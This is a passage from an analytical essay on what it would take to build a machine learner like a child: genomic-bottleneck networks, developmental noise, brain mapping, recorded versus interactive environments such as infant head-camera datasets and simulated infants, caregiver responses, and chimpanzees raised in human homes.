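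Five years later, Zador and three colleagues tested whether a small description can produce a working network (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used a small neural network as the genome for a large one. They gave every neuron in the large network a label of binary digits, which they compare to the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the connections in the large network.

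To find a good small network, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and then replaced the large network's connections with the reproductions. They repeated these steps, 500 times for the simplest task, recognising handwritten digits. They then tested the large network on new images with the connections the small one had generated, before any further training. Random guessing would have been right 10 percent of the time on both of the tasks below.

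| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits, smaller "genome" | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, the score on digits fell to chance, so the score depended on the pattern of the connections and not just their typical size. How much a network could be compressed varied a lot with the task. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed nearly perfect at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression.

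A human genome would need a factor in the hundreds of thousands, far beyond any of these. Larger networks may be easier to compress, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. But this gives only a minimum size for the small network, and nobody has shown that a network near that size could generate something as capable as a brain.

The experiment also copied connections that the large network had learned back into the small one, as if a parent's learning changed the genes in her eggs. This made the search easier than it is for real evolution, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. Their result shows that compact descriptions of useful networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them.

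Their findings on later learning go against part of Zador's original argument. The networks for photographs started at a higher score but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score by training. A network generated for digits and then trained on pictures of clothing learned slightly more slowly than one with a random start. Transfer worked better from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. When the small network generated only the large network's first layer, the large one reached 50 percent correct in about 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied the original layer directly. So a compressed inheritance can help with new tasks, but in these tests the benefit depended on how general the inherited features were.

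*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea, using memory tasks such as reporting whether the last *n* digits of a binary sequence contain an odd number of ones. The network consists of copies of one module, and a second, small network generates the links between the copies. When the researchers trained the links directly, the number of trainable parameters grew in proportion to the length the network had to remember. When they used the small network, the number stayed almost constant. The connections that read out the answer still needed training for each length, so the small network gives a shorter description of part of the learner but not an innate ability to do the tasks.

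*L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) compares two kinds of genome in simulated animals that evolved to find food. One kind lists every neural connection, and the other consists of rules for growing the network. The animals with growth rules did 2.7 times as well as the others in the surroundings where they evolved and 5.8 times as well in new ones, as one would expect if the lists had stored details of the original surroundings.

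The small networks show what rules could do, but not which rules a human genome uses. Researchers still disagree about how likely two nearby neurons in the cortex are to connect. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules*, also from 2026, describes the findings as heterogeneous and quite controversial.

### The egg and the womb

Shuvaev's small network needs a program to feed it the labels of each pair of neurons and put its outputs in the right places. The compression figures include neither this program nor the layout of the large network. The human genome depends on a cell much as the small network depends on this program.

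Developmental systems theory turns this dependence into a general objection. Susan Oyama, whose book *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) is its best-known statement, denied that the information for building an organism is in the genes before development begins. Human DNA left in a test tube of water, for example, will not develop into a baby. She argued that the information arises during development, as genes interact with everything else an organism inherits, including the egg cell, the womb and the surroundings in which members of the species normally grow up.

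Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, agree that the genome is not a blueprint. The parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the building, whereas most traits depend on very many genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. They compare the genome's role to that of the compressed numbers in a variational autoencoder, a kind of machine-learning model. The model's encoder compresses images, of horses for instance, into a few numbers, and its decoder expands such numbers into new images of horses. In their comparison, evolution corresponds to the encoder, the genome contains the compressed numbers, and the developing embryo corresponds to the decoder.

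The embryo also has to build its decoder as it develops, whereas an autoencoder's layers all exist before decoding starts. A fertilised egg starts with proteins, and with DNA packaged so that proteins can reach only some of it. The proteins and packaging determine which genes are active first. The products of those genes alter the cell and the packaging, so after a few divisions different cells use different parts of the same genome.

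Mitchell and Cheney find the developmental systems view "decidedly vague" and object to its refusal to give the genome any special status. They point out that the egg's proteins and the packaging of its DNA come from the genome of the previous generation. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the egg is an independent source of information. But that genome is the mother's, and the baby inherits only half of it. The mother's genome also acted inside cells that descended from another egg. So even if everything in the egg traces back to genes, some of those genes are not the baby's, and her genome alone is still an incomplete description of her.

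The objection also changes how we should read the figure of 775 megabytes. The length of φ depends on what Init, the procedure that turns it into a newborn, already contains. If Init held a complete newborn, φ could be a single bit that means "go". The human genome is short partly because it doesn't have to specify everything the embryo needs. Mitchell and Cheney note that the relevant physics and chemistry are already given, including the way proteins fold and the tension in cell membranes. A builder who wanted to run a real human genome on a computer would have to program all of this.

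A builder may be able to avoid this by replacing the decoder. The machine only has to respond as the typical learner would to whatever happens to it, and a different Init with a different φ might produce such a machine. It would need neither an egg nor a womb, just as Shuvaev's networks do not need surface molecules. I think this answers the objection if the claim is that such a machine could never be built. But the human genome still wouldn't serve as a ready-made specification, because the new decoder could not use human DNA, and the builder would have to find the new φ another way. To tell whether the machine had left anything out, the builder would also have to know what the egg and the womb contribute.

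### Identical genes in the same enclosure

Even if the builder has the genome and a decoder, and describes the environment correctly, the same description could produce different learners.

In 2013 Julia Freund and colleagues put forty genetically identical female mice in one large enclosure for three months. They measured how widely and evenly each mouse covered the territory, a quantity called *roaming entropy*, and counted new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The mice became less alike over the three months. According to a later review, *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming explained about 20 percent of the differences in the number of new neurons.

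Later experiments found the same divergence. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 mice for twelve weeks, during which the differences between individuals increased. Some kept roaming as much as before, while others gradually roamed less. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared forty genetically identical females in such an enclosure with forty in standard cages. The mice in the enclosure varied more than the caged mice in some traits but not in others. How much genetically identical animals diverge therefore depends partly on how much their surroundings allow them to do.

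These mice had the same genes and shared an enclosure, but each lived with a different set of 39 companions and had different experiences. The review concludes that the cause must be the part of the environment that depends on what each animal does. That can explain how a difference grows, but not how it starts. Two identical mice in identical surroundings would do the same things and have the same experiences unless chance intervened, so either something must have differed at the beginning or random events must have made the mice diverge later. The correlation between roaming and new neurons doesn't show which came first, because a mouse whose brain already differed might roam more as a result.

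One possible early difference is maternal care. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, from 2026, reports that genetically identical mouse mothers treated their pups differently, and that these differences correlated with the pups' later behaviour and the formation of new neurons in the hippocampus. An experimenter who started recording when the mice entered the enclosure would miss these differences in care.

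*Developmental noise* means differences between individuals that neither their genes nor any measured feature of their environment accounts for. Better records of the environment can reveal the causes of some of these differences, but probably not all of them, because genes switch on and off partly at random and small numbers of molecules can determine what a cell becomes.

Marbled crayfish are useful for studying this question because the females reproduce without mating and produce clones. *The methylome of the marbled crayfish* describes the world population as effectively a single clone. *Combining Old and New Tricks*, a review of the animal's use in the laboratory, reports clutches of up to several hundred eggs. In 2008 Günter Vogt and colleagues found that genetically identical crayfish raised under the same conditions still differed in colouring, growth, lifespan, behaviour and the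 number of their sense organs. The difference in sense organs is hard to attribute to the animals' own behaviour. Lachi and colleagues cite evidence from fruit flies that links noise in the brain's wiring directly to behaviour. Individual flies differ in how a certain group of neurons connects, and these differences help to explain how each fly orients towards objects. The flies do not pass these differences on to their offspring.

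### The same network with a different seed

Neural networks have an equivalent of developmental noise. A program typically sets a network's first connections with random numbers, which it generates from a starting value called the *seed*. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained a hundred copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the initial random connections of a newly added output layer, which were a small fraction of the total. They scored almost the same on ordinary test sentences, between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, their scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

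The order of the examples is part of a network's experience, so this result mixes noise in the initial state with differences in what came later. Lachi and colleagues isolated the initial state. They changed the genomic bottleneck so that the "genome" sorts neurons into types and gives only an average connection strength and a spread for each pair of types. Each individual network then draws its own connections at random. Formally, the strength of the connection from neuron *a* of type *i* to neuron *b* of type *j* is

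*W*ₐᵦ ~ Normal(μᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼ²),

where μᵢⱼ is the average and σᵢⱼ measures the spread. If every σ were zero, the genome would always produce the same network.

They drew a hundred networks from one such genome to control a simulated four-legged robot, and tested them before any learning. Some did well on rough ground and badly on stairs, while others did the opposite, and performance on the two was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.065). In a second experiment, a hundred networks each controlled a simulated ant with normal legs and one with lengthened legs. Networks that did well in one body tended to do well in the other (*r* = 0.64).

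Lachi and colleagues also found that the random ants did better on average than a network with every connection set to its mean. They suggest that noise in development may be useful, since a varied population is more likely to include an individual suited to unexpected conditions. The comparison with the mean network is weaker evidence than it looks, because training optimised the random draws and not the mean network.

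Because chance affects development, a genome and a description of the environment specify a probability distribution over possible learners. Someone who wants a typical learner can sample one from this distribution, provided it is accurate. Copying a particular child also requires knowing how chance affected her development. A machine's builder can record the random seed and repeat the run, but nobody can do this for a baby, so the effects of chance can only be found by examining her.

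### Copying a newborn's brain

A good enough scan of a newborn's brain would capture the effects of the egg, the womb and developmental noise, so none of them would need to be specified separately. In addition to which neurons connect, the scan would have to record the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. It would also have to record the cell types, their electrical properties, and the chemical signals that spread between neurons without using connections.

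The scan would also have to capture the baby's learning rules and her timetable for growth, which a map of connections does not contain. Both depend on molecules within each cell, including the genome, which remains active long after birth.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a working model of it as separate problems. Mapping has advanced the furthest. Researchers published the first map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025) added the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body.

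Only fragments of mammalian brains have been mapped connection by connection. A project that was under way when Zador wrote in 2019 has since mapped roughly half a billion connections in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, and recorded what many of the neurons respond to. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) shows from these data that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Such a rule could shorten a description of the brain, but the mouse was an adult, and her experience may have helped to produce the pattern.

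The largest comparable piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, from an adult's cortex, and its images take up 1.4 petabytes. A newborn's brain is about 350 cubic centimetres, or 350,000 such pieces. Imaging all of it at the same resolution would produce nearly 500 million terabytes, and the connections would still have to be traced. The method also requires cutting the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, so nobody can use it on a living child. Scanners that are safe for babies cannot resolve individual connections. At most, the method could one day map the brain of a baby who had died, as an example of a typical newborn's brain.

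Working models of brains lag behind the wiring maps. The worm's map has been public for four decades, but researchers still cannot derive the worm's full behaviour from it, partly because the map omits the strengths of the connections and the effects of the chemical signals. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the emulation report, and colleagues published a simulation of most of the fly's brain. It treats every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When the researchers stimulated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But the simulated connections never change, so the model cannot learn.

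## What would a full description of the environment contain?

Even a perfect copy of a newborn would develop into a child only if the people and things around it responded to what it did. Formally, the environment determines the probability of what the learner senses next, given all it has sensed (*o*) and done (*a*) so far. A full description has to give these probabilities for every history that could occur, not just the one a child lives through.

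### Why a recording is not an environment

Turing's example of a tiny machine shows what a complete description can look like. A wheel with three positions advances one position every second, unless somebody holds a lever that stops it. A lamp lights whenever the wheel is in its third position.

| Position now | Next position if the lever is free | Next position if somebody holds the lever | Lamp |
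|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | On |

Suppose a learner works the lever and sees only the lamp. Over ten seconds it chooses ten times between holding the lever and leaving it alone, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of actions. If we know where the wheel starts, we can use the table to predict what the lamp will do in every sequence, while a ten-second film of the lamp shows what it did in only one.

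The film may not even show that the lever affects the lamp. If nobody touched the lever during filming, the lamp came on every third second, just as it would if it ran on a timer and the lever did nothing. The film is consistent with both environments, and filming for longer would not help unless somebody held the lever at least once.

A baby has far more choices than this. Even if she chose between only two actions each second, there would be about a billion billion possible histories after a minute, so nobody could write out a household's response to each one. But a short description can cover a huge number of cases, as with the connections in a brain. The rule "a spoon falls when she lets go of it" covers an enormous number of histories, including many that no child has lived through. A builder needs rules like this, or a working model that follows them.

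A *recorded stream* is a fixed record of what one child saw or heard. A machine that trains on one does have an environment in the formal sense, but its actions have no effect there:

P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ).

The machine receives the same pictures as the child who wore the camera, but its environment is different from hers. She could have kept her spoon from falling by holding on to it, whereas the spoon in the recording falls whatever the machine does.

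### Held and Hein's kittens

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether this difference matters to an animal. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in complete darkness for their first eight to twelve weeks. Each pair spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls and the rest of the day in the dark. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a post in the middle. The other sat in a small gondola on the far side of the post. Bars and chains moved the gondola whenever the first kitten walked or turned, so both kittens saw the stripes go by in much the same way, but only the first kitten's steps caused the movement.

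By the time the active kitten in a pair had learned to stretch out its paws when an experimenter lowered it towards a surface, its passive partner still had not. Held and Hein also put the kittens on a board between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, with glass over both. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones went to either side about equally often. After two days of running freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the tests too.

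The kittens in a pair had nearly the same recorded stream but lived in different environments, and they developed different abilities. This is strong evidence that a recording can lack something a learner needs, but what the passive kittens lacked is less clear. They could still move their heads and legs, so the two streams matched only approximately. They had also spent hours finding that their walking movements did not change what they saw, which may have taught them to ignore changes in their view. Or they may have been bored. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk about but had toy cars to watch also avoided the deep side later. If attention is enough, a recorded stream could teach a kitten about depth as long as it held the kitten's interest.

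Some evidence suggests that human babies notice the difference too. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen let babies of about two months and their mothers see and hear each other over a television link, then replayed part of the mother's side to the baby. The face and voice were the same but no longer responded to the baby, and the babies looked away more and seemed distressed. Philippe Rochat and colleagues did not find this effect in 1998, but Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues found it again in 1999 with a smoother switch from live to replayed video. So it remains somewhat uncertain how early babies can tell a responsive mother from a recorded one.

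### How much of a childhood has anyone recorded?

The most intensive record of one child comes from Deb Roy of the MIT Media Laboratory. Before his first child was born, he fitted his home with eleven ceiling cameras and fourteen microphones, and he recorded until the boy turned three. Roy calls this the Human Speechome Project in *New Horizons in the Study of Child Language Acquisition*, partly by analogy with the Human Genome Project, because he wanted a record of the environment to complement that of the genes. The collection has about 90,000 hours of video and 140,000 hours of audio. Three years contain only 26,280 hours, so these totals count each camera and microphone separately. From 9 to 24 months, the recordings cover 4,260 hours of the boy's life, which Roy estimates is 70 to 80 percent of his waking hours.

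A ceiling camera records a room from above rather than from the child's viewpoint, so other projects have put cameras on children's heads. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of three children between 6 and 32 months old, who wore a head camera for about two hours a week. Published totals for these recordings range from over 415 to over 500 hours. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* gives 221 hours for one child and about 140 for each of the other two.

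BabyView is a larger collection with better cameras, which also record how the head moves. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) report 868 hours from 31 families, with children between five months and three years old. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) count 34 children in the same 868 hours and also use a subset of 132 hours from a single child. According to BabyView's *Dataset* page, the second release contains 1,428 hours, and the project is aiming for 4,000.

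A child who is awake for ten hours a day has been awake for 10 × 365 × 5 = 18,250 hours by her fifth birthday. The 868 hours of BabyView, pooled across all 34 children, are about 5 percent of that.

| Recording | Children | Hours for one child | Share of 18,250 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 34 | 132 (the single-child subset) | 0.7% |
| SAYCam | 3 | 221 (the child with the most footage) | 1.2% |
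| Human Speechome | 1 | 4,260 (ages 9 to 24 months only) | 23% |

A newer project, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026), could go well beyond these figures. It placed fixed cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded for a median of 944 days, for 11.9 hours on a typical day. The total of 1.18 million hours again counts every device separately. At ten waking hours a day, 944 days contain 9,440 waking hours, so the recordings could cover at most about half the waking hours of a typical child in the project during her first five years. The real share is smaller, because the cameras kept running while children were out or asleep and covered only the main living areas.

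Pooling short recordings from many children does not give 5 percent of any one child's childhood. Raviv and colleagues found that each household has its own stable pattern of words, which brief samples fail to capture. A machine trained on all of BabyView receives something like an average of 31 homes, in which the mother's voice, the furniture and the dog's name keep changing. No child grows up in such a home, so the pooled recordings poorly describe both a typical environment and any particular one.

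Even the recorded hours are not a random sample. The parents in BabyView decide when to record and can withdraw footage afterwards, and the recordings leave out bath time. For one SAYCam child, most sessions were between seven and ten in the morning, and his recordings ended early because of the pandemic and the birth of a sibling. All three SAYCam mothers were psychologists, and in 24 of the 31 BabyView families, at least one parent had a graduate degree. Estimates from these recordings of how often parents lose their temper, or what they do at three in the morning, would probably be wrong.

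### What the cameras miss

Suppose a father lifts his daughter out of her cot while she is wearing a head camera. The video shows the ceiling and then his face, and the microphone picks up his voice. The recording omits the pressure of his hands under her arms, the warmth of his chest and the smell of his shirt. It also doesn't show how hard she pushed against him or whether she was hungry. The same spoonful of porridge is rewarding before a meal and unpleasant after a large one, so a drive such as hunger can change what a child learns from an event.

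Researchers have recovered a few of these signals. The motion sensors in the BabyView camera measure how the head turns and accelerates, which is close to what the balance organs in the inner ear detect. *EgoActive* describes wireless sensors that babies can wear at home to record sound, video and the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate. A racing heart may indicate that something excited or upset the baby, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

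A head camera also does not record where the eyes are pointing. Eye trackers can measure this in a laboratory, but *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* explains that the researchers did not use them in homes because it would have been unsafe with no experimenter present. Researchers usually assume that babies look roughly where their heads point. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites studies in which 80 percent of gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. That is accurate enough to tell which side of the room a baby is looking at. But a circle with a radius of 20 degrees takes up about a sixth of the BabyView camera's picture, and may contain both a cup and the hand holding it. If the baby's mother says "cup" at that moment, it matters which one the baby is looking at.

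Better sensors could fill many of these gaps, but they would still produce a recorded stream. Roy, who has more hours of recordings of one child than anyone in the head-camera projects, calls such recordings "dead data" for this reason.

### Simulated infants

A simulation can respond to what a learner does. MIMo (Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) is a simulated body for a learning program, with the proportions of an 18-month-old child. It has two eyes, a sense of balance, a sense of its own posture and skin that detects touch. Its most detailed version has 88 separate ways of moving, more than half of them in the fingers. It can be put in a playroom four metres square, where a physics program calculates what happens when it pushes something. If MIMo reaches a little further to the left, a ball it pushes rolls somewhere else. For the objects in that room, the program supplies exactly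 what the formal definition requires, even for histories that nobody has tried.

Mattern and colleagues argue that such control is central to how children learn about causes. A child who shakes a rattle and then stops can find out whether the shaking makes the noise. A system that only observes has to infer this from which events tend to occur together, and they suspect this severely limits how well it can cope with new situations. The wheel and lever example shows that the problem is real, but a recording is less limiting if someone in it moves the lever. Videos of children are full of people picking things up, dropping them and pushing them around.

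Aw and colleagues trained a network on BabyView video to predict one frame from an earlier frame and a few small patches of the later one. When they artificially moved a patch on a toy, for instance, the network usually predicted that the rest of the toy would move with it and the background would stay still. So a model trained on recordings can predict some of what would have happened had events gone differently. But the two frames are less than half a second apart, so the network can't predict what a father would do after his baby had cried for ten minutes.

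The simulated bodies are also much simpler than a baby's. The 2023 version of MIMo cannot hear, and its head is a rigid sphere. Its designers taught it to reach, stand up, touch parts of its own body and catch a ball, but they do not claim it learned these things as an infant would.

*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020), an earlier simulation, covers the period from the womb to the first birthday and includes changes in the body as well as in the surroundings. The simulated fetus receives no images. For three months after birth it is near-sighted, and its muscles are too weak for it to crawl or stand until later. For a human learner, these bodily changes would be part of the timetable in the initial state. Pothula and colleagues instead count the body as environment and only the brain as the learner, so the learner receives hunger from outside, as a number for the amount of food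 in the stomach. Either choice works as long as the builder draws the line in the same place in both descriptions, so that the body is neither included twice nor left out.

SEDRo also includes a simulated mother. Pothula and colleagues choose interactions from the child development literature, script them as scenes, and record the movements of actors performing them. The simulation then plays the scenes on a schedule. Pothula and colleagues call it "intractable" to program the mother for every situation. They stop at twelve months partly because they think mothers and younger babies have little back-and-forth conversation. That may be true of spoken conversation, but if Murray and Trevarthen were right, babies already react at two months when their mother's face stops responding to them, so a mother who plays recorded scenes would be a poor substitute even in the first year.

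### Replaying a real baby's movements

Simulated bodies can also help estimate sensations that cameras don't record. López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, start from an ordinary video of a baby. One program estimates where her joints are in each frame, and another makes a simulated or robotic body adopt the same posture, a technique called *motion retargeting*. The simulated skin, muscles, eyes and balance organs then produce signals the baby might have received. This method could add estimates of touch and effort to researchers' existing videos.

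Their main test used just under two minutes of video of one six-month-old. When they resized MIMo to fit her, its joints were on average less than half a centimetre from hers. The touch signals are harder to check because nobody recorded what the baby felt, so the researchers compared the simulated touches with those that experts had identified in the video. A simulated version of the iCub robot, for example, made 13 percent of its left-hand touches on the left leg, compared with 9 percent for the baby. These figures are fairly close, but they cover only which part of the body she touched. The researchers also left out contact with the floor, which must be most of what a baby lying on her back feels through her skin.

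A learning program inside the simulated body would receive richer signals than a head camera provides. But because the body's movements come from the video, the program would not control them, just as the kitten in the gondola did not control where it went. If the program did take control of the body, the simulated physics would respond to its actions, and the signals would soon stop matching what happened to the real baby.

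Existing methods each supply part of an environment. The recordings contain real people, but those people do not respond to the learner. The simulations contain objects that respond but hardly any people, and none yet has a caregiver who reacts sensibly, over several years, to whatever the learner does.

### The environment depends on who is in it

Putting the machine in a real home or school would not guarantee it the environment a child has there. Even if engineers gave the machine legs and eyes, Turing wrote, one could not send it to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it." He treated this as a practical nuisance and recommended private tuition, but the problem is more general. A machine and a child could sit in the same classroom, say the same things and still be treated differently, because the other pupils respond to what the newcomer is as well as to what it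 does.

The formal definition has no place for this unless we add one. It conditions on what the learner has sensed and done, but having a metal face is not an action. If the body belongs to the learner, the probabilities also depend on that body, *b*:

P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *b*).

If we describe a school by watching human pupils, we learn these probabilities only for learners with human bodies. To use the description for a machine, we would have to know how people respond to machines.

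Human children's surroundings also vary with their initial states. Children with certain genes are more likely to have certain experiences, which is called a *gene–environment correlation*. In 1983 the psychologists Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney described three ways this correlation arises, building on earlier work by Robert Plomin, John DeFries and John Loehlin.

A *passive* correlation arises without any action by the child, because parents usually supply both the genes and the home. Parents who read easily and enjoy it may pass on genes that make reading easier, and they also tend to own books. A builder who picks the initial state and the home separately loses this match, just as with a newborn and her mother's voice. The correlation also makes it hard to find out what the books contribute, because in ordinary families their effects are mixed with those of the genes.

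An *evocative* correlation arises when a child's characteristics influence how others treat her. A baby who smiles a lot gets more smiles and conversation than a passive or fussy one. Adoption makes this easier to study, because adoptive parents don't share the child's genes. In 1998 Thomas O'Connor and colleagues compared adopted children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour with those whose mothers did not. The adoptive parents of the first group used harsher discipline on average, probably because they were reacting to how the children behaved. The researchers also found that this could not account for most of the link between harsh parenting and difficult behaviour, so the parents' own habits probably mattered too.

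An *active* correlation arises when children choose their own surroundings. One ten-year-old spends her afternoons in the library, and her brother spends his on a football pitch. Some of the genetically identical mice in a shared enclosure also roamed more widely than others, so such differences need not start with genes. Children's choices greatly increase how much a builder has to describe. A newborn's environment may be a flat and a few people, but the description of the ten-year-old's has to cover both the library and the football pitch, even if she never goes to the pitch. Scarr and McCartney expected such choices to become more important as children grow up, and the passive correlation to become less so.

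Caregivers also adjust their facial expressions and voices to suit an infant's abilities, as extensive research cited in *EgoActive* shows. Roy found that in his own home, the adults' sentences containing a particular word became shorter as his son got closer to first saying it, and longer again afterwards. The adults may have been responding to signs that he was beginning to understand the word, or the shorter sentences may have helped him learn it. If they were responding to him, the speech in the recordings is timed to his progress, and a machine that needed two more months to learn "ball" would hear the simplest sentences containing the word too early.

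### Can we specify caregivers' dispositions instead?

One reply is that a builder only has to specify a mother's dispositions, meaning how she would behave in each kind of situation, rather than predict what she will do on a given Tuesday. For example, she might pick up a crying baby within a minute unless the baby has just been fed and is only grumbling. A set of such rules is much shorter than a record of five years, and it applies to situations that never came up. It can also cover how she adjusts to the child, such as by using short sentences for words the child is about to learn.

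This is correct as an answer to the formal problem. The environment is defined by how the surroundings would respond to each possible history, and their dispositions are how they would respond. These dispositions specify a household in the same way that the table specifies the wheel.

Nobody can write down a person's dispositions in full. Turing wanted to avoid writing an adult mind by hand, but a simulated mother who responds sensibly to anything a child might do would need much of an adult mind. This is less of an obstacle than it was when Pothula and colleagues wrote in 2020, because a large language model could now supply much of the mother's conversation. The simulated mother would also need to decide when to pick the baby up and how long to let her struggle with a shoe, and these decisions would have to resemble a parent's over several years. If the builder's goal is a machine that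 talks like an adult, starting with one and having it raise another saves little work. A researcher who wants to understand how children develop could still learn something from the attempt.

Real caregivers already have the right dispositions, so a builder who employs them doesn't have to write any down. But people may not apply those dispositions to a machine. Before the Speechome Project, Roy built a robot that could learn a few words for shapes and colours when somebody showed it objects and named them. He did not consider his own success in teaching it very significant, because he had designed the robot and knew how to talk to it. He thought other people's results would depend on how well he had coached them. He therefore recorded six mothers playing with their babies, and gave the robot the mothers' speech together with images of the toys. This solved the problem of coaching, but the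 mothers were responding to their babies and not to the robot.

A machine might avoid both problems if it looked and behaved enough like a baby for people to treat it as one without instructions. Human babies usually begin to smile at people at around six weeks. If a machine didn't start smiling until six months, its caregivers might well have become less playful with it by then, and it would have missed months of the attention that a smiling baby gets. Even with a suitable family, its late smiling would have kept it from having an ordinary environment.

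How closely the caregivers' dispositions have to match depends on what the builder is trying to reproduce. Families differ a great deal in how they treat babies, and nearly all children learn to walk and talk anyway, so a typical learner needs only caregivers who respond to it within the ordinary range. Experiments and comparisons between families could show which differences within that range affect how a child turns out. To copy one particular child, the builder would need her parents' dispositions as they were while they were raising her. The parents could not supply these a second time, because the experience has changed them.

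## What has to be built in?

Putting a different learner in the same home is one way to find out what the initial state contributes. Starting in 1931, several American psychologists tried this by raising chimpanzees as though they were human children.

### Chimpanzees raised as children

Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee called Gua with their son Donald for nine months, starting when she was seven and a half months old and he was ten months. They treated the two as brother and sister and tested both regularly. Gua was stronger than Donald and learned sooner to obey simple requests and to use a spoon and a glass, but by the end he had overtaken her in understanding speech. By the Kelloggs' count, he responded to 107 words and phrases and she to 95. Donald had also begun to copy Gua's food bark. Gua never said a word, although Winthrop Kellogg spent months trying to teach her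 "papa".

Gua lived with humans for only nine months, and had spent her first months among chimpanzees. Keith and Catherine Hayes avoided both problems with Viki, whom they took home in 1947 when she was a few days old and raised until she died at about seven. They reported that at three she did roughly as well as children her age on tests that required no language, and that she readily copied people. But after years of lessons, which began with the Hayeses shaping her lips with their fingers, she could whisper only about four words: "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up".

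So raising a chimpanzee in a human home does not give it human speech. What Gua and Viki lacked is harder to identify, because a chimpanzee differs from a baby in every part of the initial state at once. Speech may also have been an unfair test of language, since chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. Researchers began teaching American Sign Language to another chimpanzee, Washoe, in the 1960s, and by one count she learned about 350 signs, though linguists still generally regard language as uniquely human. Chimpanzees also grow up faster than children, so early comparisons at the same age favour them. Gua's and Donald's environments differed too, since her playmate was a human boy and his was a chimpanzee.

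### Core knowledge

Every learner needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. A baby who has seen a ball roll behind a sofa and come out at the other end could conclude that the ball existed all along, or that it vanished and another one appeared. Both conclusions fit what she saw, so without a preference she could not predict what the next ball will do.

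Nativists and empiricists both accept that genes supply some bias. They disagree about whether it is specific to particular subjects, such as objects or number, or applies to any subject, according to *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025).

The best-known nativist proposal comes from Elizabeth Spelke, whose experiment on hidden collisions McCarthy cited. She argues that babies start with separate systems of *core knowledge*. Her book *What Babies Know* (2022) describes six of them, which cover objects, places, number, geometrical forms, agents and social beings. Each system deals with one kind of thing, exists in other animals, and keeps working in adults. The object system, for example, represents things as holding together, moving along continuous paths and not passing through one another.

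Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. Piaget had found that babies younger than eight or nine months do not search for a hidden object, and he concluded that they do not know it still exists. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tried a test that required no searching. They showed five-month-olds a screen that lay flat on a table, swung up and over until it lay flat on the far side, and swung back, repeating this until the babies lost interest. Then they put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it, and showed each baby two events. In one, the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it went all the way over, as if the box were not there.

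The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with that movement, which suggests that they expected the box to block the screen. Baillargeon found the same preference in 1987 in babies of four and a half months. Babies who watched the two movements without a box did not show this preference.

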